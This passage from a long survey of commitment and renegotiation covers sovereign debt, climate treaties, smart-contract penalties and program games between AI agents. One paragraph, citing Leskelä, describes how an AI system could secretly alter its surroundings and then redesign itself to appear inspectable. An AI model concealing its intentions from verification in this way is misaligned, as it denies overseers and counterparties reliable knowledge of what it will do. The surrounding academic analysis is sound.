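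If income is uncertain, a simple deposit might not last through several bad years, so the country would need to pay a foreign company in advance for insurance that paid out whenever lenders would have provided money. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that, under fairly general conditions, lending to small countries must depend on direct sanctions. Eaton and Gersovitz had assumed that a defaulter would find it hard to save because creditors might seize its foreign assets. But then the country repays because of its creditors' legal powers, and its reputation alone would not be enough.

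### Repayment as a continuing bargain

In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), Bulow and Rogoff describe how sanctions could support lending even if nobody imposes them. Creditors can ask courts in their own countries to seize a defaulter's exports, which forces it to trade by secret and expensive routes. Peruvian officials estimated that this would cost their country 10 to 15 per cent of the value of its trade. In the model, the debtor and its creditors bargain each year over what it will pay to trade freely.

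The creditors' share of the country's exports is the smallest of three numbers:

(γ + d)/(2γ + d + r), (P − 1)/P and β.

The first is what they would get if the two sides took turns making offers. Here d is the country's discount rate, r is the world interest rate and γ is the rate at which unsold goods spoil. The other two are limits on what the country will accept. It could consume its goods at home, where they are worth 1 each instead of P, or export them without an agreement and lose a share β to sanctions.

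Suppose exports are worth 100 a year and sanctions would cost the country 12 a year, which is the smallest of the three amounts. The country then pays 12 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, its debt is worth 240, even if it has promised to pay 400. Reducing the promise to 360 would make no difference to either side. The threat of sanctions survives renegotiation because creditors charge for waiving them.

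The parties may deliberately set the debt too high for the country to pay in full. Creditors can often observe how much the country can pay but cannot prove it in court, so the contract cannot tie payments to that amount. If the debt is high, creditors can collect more in good years and settle for less in bad ones.

Bulow and Rogoff also argue that a rise in world interest rates can help a country that already owes as much as it can be made to pay. Creditors become more impatient to invest their money elsewhere, so they settle for less. This happens only if the first of the three numbers is the smallest. The model assumes that the country is less patient than its creditors, which makes that number greater than one half. If sanctions cost only 10 to 15 per cent of trade, that cost determines the payment instead, and higher interest rates do not reduce what the country pays each year.

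### Lenders who cannot commit either

In a 2000 journal article, Kletzer and Wright consider what happens if courts cannot enforce anyone's promises. The plan to default and save then fails at the third step, because once the country has deposited its 18, the foreign bank has no reason to return the money unless it expects to gain from later dealings with the country.

Kletzer and Wright also replace permanent exclusion with a punishment that benefits the lender who enforces it, like the penance in the prisoner's dilemma. If the country fails to pay the 20, the lender makes no further loans until it does. By defaulting, the country consumes 20 more in the good year and 18 less in the following bad year, and then faces the same demand. This deters default as effectively as permanent exclusion does. The lender has no reason to relent in the bad year, because a new loan of 18 would only break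 even, whereas waiting another year brings in 20.

If a rival lent the country the 18, the original lender could wait until that loan came due and then offer to forgive the country in return for 19. The country would rather pay this than the 20 it owed the rival, so it would cheat the rival. Rivals who foresee this will not lend. Kletzer and Wright call this strategy "cheat the cheater" and show that no group of lenders can gain by making a separate deal with the country.

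The two results differ because Bulow and Rogoff assume that somebody will make foreign banks and insurers keep their promises. That assumption is realistic for an ordinary saver, since governments hold large sums abroad, but less realistic for a defaulter, whose creditors may seize its savings. According to Eaton and Gersovitz, banks took Iranian deposits in 1979 to cover Iran's debts.

Lending without any enforcement also requires patient governments. Kletzer and Wright use the average variability of output in Latin America in the 1980s to calculate that even a strongly risk-averse country would need a discount factor of at least 0.92 to borrow anything, and at least 0.96 to even out its consumption completely. A government that expects to lose office soon may be less patient than this.

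### How much creditors lose

Creditors usually lose part of their money but rarely all of it. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, studied 327 restructurings of debts to private foreign creditors between 1815 and 2023. The average haircut, which is the percentage by which the new promised payments are worth less than the old ones, was 42 per cent. Creditors lost everything in only about 3 per cent of cases, mostly after wars, revolutions or the break-up of a country. In about half of the restructurings, the government got more time to pay but no reduction in the amount it owed.

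A country may restructure several times before a default is over. Two successive haircuts of 30 per cent on all its debt would cost creditors 51 per cent altogether. Graf von Luckner and colleagues therefore also calculated the total loss for each default, taking into account how much of the debt each deal covered.

| Type of debt | Average loss per restructuring | Average loss per default |
|---|---|---|
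| Bonds, 1815–1970 | 51% | 46% |
| Bank loans, 1970–1997 | 34% | 47% |
| Bonds, since 1998 | 42% | 47% |

Bank lenders seemed to do relatively well in the 1980s, but only because they agreed to a series of small reductions. More than a third of all defaults took at least two restructurings to resolve, and some took seven. The pattern has continued. Ukraine's bondholders agreed to postpone payments in 2022 and then accepted a reduction in 2024. Ghana, Sri Lanka and Zambia also restructured their bonds that year.

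In their paper in Rogoff's honour, Graf von Luckner and colleagues see these repeated, partial defaults as support for the model of constant renegotiation. The defaults fit Kletzer and Wright's theory just as well, since its lenders also keep renegotiating simple loans. Neither theory explains the delays in reaching a settlement. In both, the parties know everything they need to reach an efficient agreement immediately, yet nineteenth-century defaults often lasted decades. Modern defaults are shorter but often begin with a deal too small to end the crisis.

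### How long exclusion lasts, and who enforces it

Early studies suggested that lenders soon forgave a default, and that countries could often borrow again within two years at little extra cost. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, found a different pattern when they accounted for the size of lenders' losses, or haircuts, in 180 restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. If a country's haircut was 22 percentage points larger, the extra interest it paid over safe bonds was 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. The country was also only half as likely to regain access to international markets in any given year.

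Lenders may be punishing countries that imposed large haircuts, or they may consider them riskier. Haircuts tend to be larger in poor countries and after deep recessions, conditions that would make lenders cautious anyway. Cruces and Trebesch allow for lasting differences between countries, but the two explanations are still hard to tell apart if a country's prospects worsen during the crisis.

Lawsuits are another explanation for exclusion. The United States and Britain weakened sovereign immunity in the 1970s, and specialised hedge funds later began buying defaulted debt cheaply and suing for the full amount. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, counted 158 cases against 34 governments in American and British courts between 1976 and 2010. Fewer than 10 per cent of debt crises led to lawsuits in the 1980s and early 1990s, but the share later rose to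 about half.

Governments almost stopped borrowing abroad in years when creditors were suing to seize their assets. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing such a lawsuit in London or New York issued a bond there. These governments borrowed more at home, and companies from the same countries could still borrow abroad. This suggests that the lawsuits kept the governents out of foreign markets, since a general loss of confidence in the country would probably have affected companies too.

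If an old creditor can threaten to intercept new loans, a defaulter can be excluded from borrowing even when new lenders want to lend and have no interest in punishing it. In *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* (2015), Schumacher and colleagues found that creditors are more likely to sue after large haircuts. Lawsuits may therefore account for some of the longer exclusion that Cruces and Trebesch observed after such haircuts.

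### Creditors who refuse to settle

A single lender can decide alone whether to renegotiate, but a bond may have thousands of owners. Suppose 100 creditors are owed 1 each, and the country can pay only 60 in total. They would all be better off accepting 0.6 each than prolonging the default. But if 99 of them accept, the country may pay the last one in full to end the dispute, so each creditor would like to be the one who refuses. Bonds that require every owner's consent to new terms are therefore hard to change, like contracts protected by Davis's trust with many beneficiaries.

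Argentina defaulted in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 it offered its creditors new bonds worth much less than the old ones. More than 90% accepted. NML Capital, part of a hedge fund group, was one of the holdouts, the creditors who refused. In *NML v. Argentina*, it relied on a clause promising that Argentina would treat its old bonds as equal to its other debts. A New York court ordered Argentina not to pay the creditors who had accepted unless it also paid NML in full. Argentina was willing to pay the holders of the new bonds but not NML, so in 2014 it defaulted again. In 2016 it paid the holdouts more than $10 billion.

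The order gave creditors a reason to refuse future restructurings, because holdouts could now block payments to everyone else. In 2017, another creditor persuaded a New York court to freeze a payment from the Republic of Congo to its bondholders. Greece has chosen to repay in full the €6.4 billion of foreign-law bonds held by creditors who refused its restructuring. Until mid-2017, Venezuela paid its bondholders on time while its people lacked basic food and medicine. Schumacher and colleagues cite press reports that it did so mainly because it feared lawsuits.

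Governments have responded by making their bonds easier to renegotiate. A collective action clause lets a specified majority of bondholders accept new terms for everyone. If the required majority is 75 per cent, 75 of the 100 creditors can accept 0.6 each and bind the other 25. Newer clauses can combine the votes of several bond issues, which makes it harder for a fund to block a deal by buying a large part of one small issue. According to a 2016 International Monetary Fund report, 75 per cent of new government bonds in emerging markets contained such clauses. Euro-area governments introduced collective action clauses in 2013, partly to discourage lawsuits. Holdouts can still defeat the vote if they own enough of the debt.

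### The price of making debt hard to restructure

Debt that is hard to restructure can be cheaper to issue, because creditors expect to lose less in a crisis. Suppose a country borrows 100 for a year, the safe interest rate is 5 per cent, there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis, and creditors break even on average.

| | Haircut in a crisis | Payment in a normal year | Payment in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
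| Easy to restructure | 40% | 109.4 | 65.6 |
| Hard to restructure | 20% | 107.1 | 85.7 |

Debt that is harder to renegotiate saves the country about 2 in a normal year but costs it 20 more in a crisis, when it can least afford to pay. The country pays 105 on average with either kind of debt, so a lower interest rate is not a benefit in itself. The country may also have to bear the costs of lawsuits and a longer crisis.

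Making debt harder to restructure can still be worthwhile if it changes what the country or its lenders do. A government that could easily reduce its debts might borrow too much, or default when it could afford to pay. Lenders who expected this might refuse to lend. But if most crises are due to bad luck, harder debt mainly takes away the country's insurance against them. Schumacher and colleagues report that economists disagree about whether the better incentives outweigh the lost insurance. Some think stronger creditor rights improve the market by discouraging avoidable defaults, while Patrick Bolton and Olivier Jeanne argue that debt can become too hard to restructure even when judged at the time of borrowing.

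Some evidence suggests that investors value enforceability. Bonds issued under foreign law, which governments cannot change themselves, typically sell for more than similar bonds under domestic law. This supports the claim that stronger creditor rights reduce borrowing costs, but does not show that the savings justify the additional costs in a crisis. Schumacher and colleagues did not try to compare the two, and their evidence on lost market access covers only the costs after a default.

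## Theory and record of treaties

Bondholders can outvote a creditor who refuses to settle, but countries cannot force another country to join a treaty. Few treaties give anyone the power to punish a member that breaks them. Enforcement is hardest when a treaty provides a public good, such as a stable climate, which countries enjoy whether or not they contribute to it. If one country stops contributing, the others can retaliate by contributing less, but then they suffer too.

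### How many countries can cooperate

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses renegotiation-proofness to work out how many countries can make such a threat credible. Suppose a contribution costs a country 6 and brings 3 to every country, including the contributor. No country would contribute alone, because it would lose 3. If five countries all contribute, each gains 5 × 3 − 6 = 9.

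Barrett extends the penance from the two-player prisoner's dilemma to many countries, so an offender has to contribute alone for one period. During the penance, the offender gets −3 and each of the others gets 3. With five countries, the others could each get 9 by forgiving the offender, so the threat is not credible. With three, each would get 3 × 3 − 6 = 3 from cooperation, the same as during the penance, so the punishers have no reason to relent. In the two-player game, the victim always gets more during the penance than from cooperation, but in a larger group each punisher also loses the other punishers' contributions.

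More generally, let c be the cost of contributing. Let d be what each contribution is worth to a country that contributes, and b what it is worth to one that does not. The punishers get b, and would get dN − c by forgiving, so N countries can all cooperate only if

dN − c ≤ b, which means N ≤ (b + c)/d.

Each country's gain from the whole agreement is therefore at most what a non-contributing country gains from a single contribution. The table applies this to a world of five countries, where b and d are both 3. Countries outside the agreement contribute nothing but still benefit from it.

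| Cost of contributing | Total gain if all five contribute | Most countries that can credibly cooperate | Total gain with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 3 | 27 |
| 9 | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| 12 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

All five countries can cooperate only when cooperation brings them little. In one of Barrett's examples, a contribution costs 149 and gives each country a benefit of 1. Up to 150 countries can then cooperate, but each has a net gain of only 1.

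Barrett gets the same limits in this example by assuming that members always keep their promises but are free not to join. When contributing costs 6, three countries form a stable agreement. If one left, the other two would gain nothing by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its payoff of 3. If a fourth joined, it could leave again without ending the agreement and would then get 9 instead of 6. Barrett concludes that the main obstacle is getting countries to take part, not getting members to comply. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) attributes the small agreements in models of this second kind entirely to their test of stability, which requires that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

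### Ways around the limit

The limit in Barrett's repeated game depends on every innocent country taking part in the punishment. Suppose contributing costs 6 and only two of the four innocent countries stop contributing to punish the offender, while the offender and the other two contribute. The two punishers each get 3 × 3 = 9, as much as under full cooperation, so they gain nothing by forgiving. The offender gets 3 instead of 9, and this loss outweighs the 3 it gained by cheating if the discount factor is at least one half. All five countries can then cooperate. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), Asheim and Holtsmark found that sufficiently patient countries can always sustain an efficient agreement that passes the weak test (WRP). They conclude that countries need not choose between a narrow but deep treaty and a broad but shallow one.

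Barrett had considered such punishments and rejected them, because the innocent countries that keep contributing also get only 3. Together, the four innocent countries earn 24 during the punishment and would earn 36 by forgiving, so the two that lose could pay the two punishers to relent. The disagreement is about whose consent a renegotiation needs. Under the weak test, a single country that does not gain from forgiveness can block it. Barrett requires every innocent country to do at least as well by punishing as by forgiving or, if the countries can pay each other, requires this only of the group as a whole. Barrett's requirement seems more realistic for diplomats who meet regularly and can bargain over money.

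Countries could also form several small groups. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* shows that groups of two or three can cooperate under one treaty if the discount factor is at least one half and each group punishes only its own members. But each group considers only the benefits to its own members, so in a world of 12 similar countries, members of a group of three would make only a quarter of the efficient cut in emissions. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett instead proposes that all countries take part but contribute less. He finds that countries often do better with this kind of treaty, although it requires a somewhat weaker standard of rationality.

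In *Keeping climate in check*, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou propose a punishment that shifts emission cuts between countries without changing the total. Suppose three countries each have a target of cutting emissions by 10 units, and one falls short by 3. In the next period, its target might rise to 14 while the others' targets fall to 8, keeping the total at 30. If 30 is the best total for the group, no other plan could make all three better off, so the punishment passes even the strong test (SRP). The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, instead added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next target and left the other targets alone. In the example, the total would rise to 33.9, and all three countries could gain by agreeing to lower it. Heitzig and colleagues' proposal assumes that the countries have already agreed on their targets and that cutting emissions by one more unit costs the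 same everywhere, as it would with a well-functioning market in emission permits.

Members can also threaten to restrict trade with a country that stays out. This can be more credible than a threat to pollute, because they don't have to give up the public good to carry it out. However, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking the two issues at best gives countries a coordination problem, which they may fail to solve. In their experiment, the link could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the public good. Side payments can bring in countries that would otherwise lose by joining, if the others are willing to pay.

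### A laboratory test of two odd predictions

Barrett's model has two implications that contradict common sense. The first is that cooperation should increase when contributing becomes more expensive, because the punishers then have less to gain from resuming cooperation. The second is that the number of countries that cooperate should not depend on the total number of countries, since the limit depends only on b, c and d.

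Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested both predictions with 40 students in Oslo. Twenty played in groups of five on the first day, and the other twenty in groups of ten on the second. In each round, players received 6, 12 or 21 units of money, which they could either keep or give up so that everyone in their group received 3 units. After each round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing. Partway through each day, Helland and Hovi explained the penance strategy. From then on, they also drew lots to decide which players should contribute, so that the players did not have to work this out themselves.

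| Group size and cost | Predicted share contributing | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 players, cost 6 | 60% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 players, cost 12 | 100% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 players, cost 6 | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 players, cost 12 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 players, cost 21 | 70% | 23% | 24% |

The predictions are Helland and Hovi's. Barrett's formula gives 80 per cent for the last row but predicts a change in the same direction. Players in fact contributed less when contributing cost more, even after they had learned the strategy. The number of contributors also rose with group size. At a cost of 6, before the strategy was explained, about two players contributed in a group of five and about five in a group of ten.

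The first result is strong evidence that people do not behave as the model predicts. The second is weaker because different students played in the small and large groups. The experiment also provides little evidence about renegotiation itself, since the players could not talk to each other. Cooper and Kühn's experiments suggest that what people can say matters a good deal, although Van Damme had argued that players would see the case for forgiveness without talking.

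Low contributions are also consistent with the theory in one respect, because a group in which nobody ever contributes passes the weak test too. The groups of ten at a cost of 6 are harder to reconcile with the theory, because more players contributed than the supposed maximum of three. Some may have done so out of goodwill. Helland and Hovi had told the players that the experiment was about climate cooperation, and those who said they cared more about the climate than the money contributed far more often, although their choices could not affect the climate.

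### What treaties let their members change

Real treaties seldom spell out punishments, but many do specify how members can change the terms or leave.

| Clause | What it allows | Whose agreement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duration | the treaty ends on a set date unless members renew it | every country that is to remain a member |
| Renegotiation | members change the terms | all members, or a specified majority |
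| Escape | a member suspends an obligation for a time, in specified circumstances | usually nobody else's |
| Withdrawal | a member leaves after giving notice | nobody else's |

A withdrawal clause lets a country lawfully abandon a treaty on its own, although the notice period gives the others time to respond. An escape clause lets it do so for a single obligation only. These clauses make a treaty less credible, but without them some countries might refuse to sign.

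The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied these choices using random samples of treaties registered with the United Nations. The largest sample covers 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that states were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they were less certain of its future effects and more averse to risk. They were less likely to do so when renegotiation would be costly.

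Italy and some other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them forever before they knew how the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would work. The negotiators therefore agreed that the treaty would last 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. In 1995, the members made it permanent. A member can still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

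Koremenos's results fit the idea that states give up some credibility in return for flexibility when they are unsure about the future. The results do not measure how much cooperation is lost this way, because states that choose short treaties may face problems on which they could never have agreed to a longer one. Limited terms can also create a ratchet effect. As Harstad (2020) points out, the climate agreements signed in Kyoto and Paris both set commitments for five years at a time. A country that invests in clean energy may therefore worry that the others will expect deeper cuts from it in the next round.

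### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has come close to full cooperation. Almost every country is a member, and together they have phased out the most harmful chemicals. The two main climate agreements have achieved much less.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | almost every country | 37 countries with emission targets | every member, according to its own pledge |
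| Penalty for staying out | restrictions on trade in the chemicals | none | none |
| Penalty for missing a target | possible trade restrictions | 1.3 times the shortfall added to the next target | none |

According to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, most of Kyoto's 192 signatories had no emission target. Members that missed their targets could postpone the penalty or leave, as Canada did in 2012. Montreal's members can tighten their rules more easily than Kyoto's could, because a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member.

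Barrett credits Montreal's trade restrictions with deterring countries from staying out, and noted in 1998 that Kyoto had nothing similar. But Montreal also addressed an easier problem. Banning the chemicals was so cheap compared with the benefits that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no others did, so the additional gains from cooperation were, in Barrett's terms, small. The treaty mainly had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

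Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own pledges, so almost all of them could join, but the agreement does little to stop them from abandoning those pledges. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is also due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports. Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) describes a UN estimate from October 2026 that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if the other countries keep their pledges. That is 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier, and the Paris goal is to keep warming well below 2°C.

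The remaining members also find it hard to strengthen the agreement, because major decisions at their annual conferences require consensus. In Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, they agreed on 36 items but not on an overall pact, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They also report that many developing countries objected to the EU's charge on imports whose production causes high emissions. Such trade measures might make climate cooperation easier to enforce, but they can also make an agreement harder to reach.

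The importance of enforcement is hard to judge from these treaties, because states choose which ones to join and help write the terms. Countries usually comply with treaties even though sanctions are rare, and Barrett describes a dispute over why. Abram and Antonia Chayes took this compliance as evidence that countries respect international law and do not need the threat of sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that countries comply easily because they avoid treaties that would require much of them. High compliance with Paris would not settle the question, since countries can pledge what they already intended to do. Nor does Montreal's success establish that similar trade restrictions would have saved Kyoto, which required much more expensive changes.

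The American exit from Paris is a somewhat better test of whether countries retaliate, because it followed a change of president rather than a change in the treaty. Barrett's theory suggests that the other members would not retaliate by polluting more if doing so would hurt them too. There is little sign of retaliation so far. Harlan reports that emissions in the G20 group of large economies slowed in 2025, with the United States as the main exception. But that was before the exit took effect, and countries that had pledged only what suited them would have behaved the same way.

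## Whether artificial agents can make commitments that are immune to renegotiation

A country can abandon a treaty because nobody holds anything that it would forfeit by leaving. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically, can take control of money in advance and pay it out later, whatever the owner then wants. Holden and Malani give the example of a tenant who has $600 on 29 September, owes $600 in rent on 1 October, and would like to spend $25 on dinner. If the tenant buys the dinner, a standing order at a bank will fail, but a smart contract can set the $600 aside beforehand so that the tenant cannot spend it.

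This stops the tenant from reneging, but the tenant and the landlord can still renegotiate. If they later agree on a rent of $500, the program still transfers $600, and the landlord sends $100 back. To prevent this, the program would have to do something the two cannot undo between themselves.

### Penalties that nobody can waive

One possibility is for each of the warehouse firms to deposit 15 with a program that is connected to a stock-counting device and gives both deposits to strangers as soon as anything goes missing. The thief then ends up with 25 and the victim with −5, just as if the building had stayed locked. The firms could agree to reopen a locked building, but they can't reverse this penalty by agreement because strangers already have the money. The program has to act quickly, though. If it waited a day for the firms to confirm the theft, both would report that nothing was missing,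 because the victim too would rather have 10 than −5.

Holden and Malani argue that penalties of this kind could provide the commitment that remedies for hold-up require. They apply the idea to Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey's contract with a single final offer and a default trade. In their example, Apple buys glass from Corning. If Apple makes a second offer or blocks the default trade, the program takes a large sum from Apple, sends it to randomly generated accounts and publishes the keys, so that anyone can collect the money. Apple and Corning cannot bribe the recipients beforehand, because nobody knows who they will be. But Apple could try to collect the money itself, so a program that destroyed the money would be safer.

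A court would find it hard to intervene. Holden and Malani explain that reversing a payment on a blockchain takes a majority of the network's computing power or of its tokens, which no court has. If a court instead ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the program could add the same amount to Apple's penalty.

Apple and Corning can still get around the program by signing a second contract. Suppose the agreed price is 20, and Apple could use its bargaining position to push it down to 15. Apple pays the 20 but also gets Corning to sell it another batch of glass, normally worth 30, for 25. Penalising every second order would prevent a lot of honest trade, and penalising only cheaper orders could catch price cuts that reflect a real fall in Corning's costs. Holden and Malani suggest giving the program access to the companies' messages and bank accounts, which both should accept at the start because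 both want the commitment. They admit that it could not monitor conversations in person. The commitment therefore depends on how well the surveillance detects side deals, which neither company has much reason to report when the penalty goes to strangers. The hidden coin toss of Attar and colleagues, which could also run on a blockchain, needs less surveillance because the agent gains by reporting a new offer.

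Rigid penalties also block changes that both sides want for good reasons, and they can punish an employee's mistake, such as sending a draft offer too early. They work only if the parties have enough money or credit to pay them. Holden and Malani recommend locking a whole contract only if the parties expect to lose more from hold-up than from inflexibility. They offer a design argument, without evidence from companies that have tried it.

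### Changing the program or the ledger

Some smart contracts include a way to change their terms. On Ethereum, a blockchain built to run such programs, developers often use a proxy, a contract that forwards users' requests to a second contract containing the working code. If the proxy is upgradeable, whoever holds the right key can redirect the requests to new code.

How far this weakens the commitment depends on who holds the key. If nobody does, the program's terms cannot change. If a change needs every party's digital signature, the parties have commitment with renegotiation. If one party holds the key alone, it can renege, although it may choose not to if the existing terms suit it, like the seller in the model of Brzustowski and colleagues.

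Most smart contracts are not upgradeable. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) finds that 14.2 per cent of the 50 million contracts that existed in September 2022 were proxies. Of those, 32.2 per cent allowed upgrades, or about 4.6 per cent of all contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) puts the upgradeable share at 3 per cent of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) finds that only 583 of 32,186 proxies, or 1.8 per cent, had ever been upgraded to new code.

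These counts give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a program that controls millions of dollars, so they may understate how much money depends on code that somebody can change. They also do not separate keys that one party holds from keys that all parties share. A key can weaken a commitment without being used, if people expect its holder to use it when enough is at stake.

Even code without a key depends on the people who run the network. In 2016, investors put ether, Ethereum's currency, into the DAO, a fund that was supposed to run on smart contracts instead of managers. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into an account that blocked withdrawals for several weeks. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract that let the investors reclaim it. A minority rejected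 the change and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic.

This was more like a parliament cancelling a private contract than a renegotiation, because the attacker never agreed to it. Two firms that regretted a penalty would be unlikely to get the same treatment, since they would have to persuade most of a network of strangers who want the ledger to stay reliable. A blockchain is therefore better at preventing the parties to a small contract from changing it than at preventing everyone else from overriding a very large one.

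### Delegates who can receive new orders

Another way to commit is to hand a decision to somebody with different incentives. For example, a company can base its manager's pay partly on sales, so that rivals expect the company to produce a lot and therefore produce less themselves. This works only if the rivals believe that the company has described the manager's contract accurately and that the contract won't change.

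*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz 1991) asks whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can serve as a commitment. Such a contract cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent, and if the agent and the employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. When they fail, terms that an employer includes only to encourage effort or share risk may also commit the agent in dealings with others. These terms are more believable than an announced threat because the employer has a separate reason to keep them.

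*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) examines what happens when the parties can rewrite the contract at the last moment. In a bargaining game like one in the paper, a proposer offers a responder either 1 or 3 out of 4 units, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder would accept 1, so the proposer offers 1. To get more, the responder first signs a contract with a backer, promising to pay the backer 1 if it accepts either offer and nothing if it refuses. The responder now gains nothing by accepting an offer of 1, so it can credibly refuse. A proposer who expects this offers 3, and the responder keeps 2 after paying the backer.

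If the backer can see the offer, the plan fails. After an offer of 1, the backer would get nothing from a refusal, so it would reduce its fee to 0.5, and the responder would then accept. But if the backer cannot see the offer, it may suspect a trick and insist on the full 1, because a responder who had been offered 3 would also like a lower fee. The threat can then survive, even though the two are free to renegotiate. The backer's ignorance does not help in another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

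Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont, in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to discourage a rival from entering its market. The rival sees the contract before deciding whether to enter. If it enters, the union can propose new terms, but by then the firm has private information that makes it harder for the two to agree on a change. The original contract may therefore still keep the rival out. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) let the parties rewrite a public contract in secret. They found that announcing the contract could still have some commitment value, depending on how each side's actions affected the other's payoffs and best response.

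These models suggest that an owner would find it hard to commit by delegating to an AI system they can re-instruct or retrain. Unlike the responder, who needed the backer's consent to change the fee, an owner can change the system's instructions without its consent. If the owner can also read the whole negotiation, no missing information makes a change risky. The other side would have to verify the instructions and also that they won't change before the system acts.

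In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä explains why even checking an AI system's current instructions could be difficult. Early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced systems could read each other's source code, but systems trained by machine learning may be as hard to interpret as brains, and researchers still cannot fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. A system could also secretly change something in its surroundings, then redesign itself to be easy to inspect. Leskelä suggests that AI systems could jointly build a much more powerful arbitrator to verify their intentions, but doubts that the extra trade would always justify building it. An arbitrator that checked intentions only when a deal was signed would also not prevent an owner from retraining the system afterwards.

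### Programs that read each other

Game theorists can set these difficulties aside by studying program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing an action. In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another. The punishment happens at the same time as the defection, so the players have no chance to renegotiate it.

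Programs can still clash when the players want different things. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants each choose one of three possible times for a meeting. The two people meet only if the assistants choose the same time.

| Time both choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
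|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No common choice | 0 | 0 |

Each player might expect the other to submit a flexible program, which tries for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never changes its choice. The best reply is then an inflexible program. If both players reason this way, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and the players don't meet.

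DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step, which works as follows:

1. Each program checks whether the other also has a renegotiation step. If not, it follows its original instructions.
2. If both have one, each program works out what the two sets of original instructions would lead to.
3. If both propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow the original instructions.

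If both programs propose slot 3 whenever the original choices clash, each player gets 1 instead of nothing. Unlike the warehouse firms, the players have no agreement that this change could undermine, because the clash was an accident and not a punishment.

The players might now disagree about which improvement to propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by letting each program list many acceptable outcomes, and the list can depend on the other program. Player 1 can list every outcome that gives player 2 no more than 1, because player 2 would get 1 even by conceding completely. Player 2 can make the corresponding list, and slot 3 is on both. Under the paper's assumptions, neither player expects to lose by including such outcomes. If both include them, each is sure of at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto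 improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes this as guaranteeing each player no less than its least preferred trade.

The guarantee is modest. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average, but a player who listed it as acceptable would give the other a reason to reject any outcome that gave the other less than 2. More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both may make only tiny concessions and finish barely above 1 each, even though every round brings some improvement.

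The result also requires the players to submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and read each other's code exactly. They must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In the later *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni identifies a weakness in the program with lists. The program offers the fallback to any program that can renegotiate in the same way, so the other player has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks a more conditional offer would solve this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

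### When a fallback encourages higher demands

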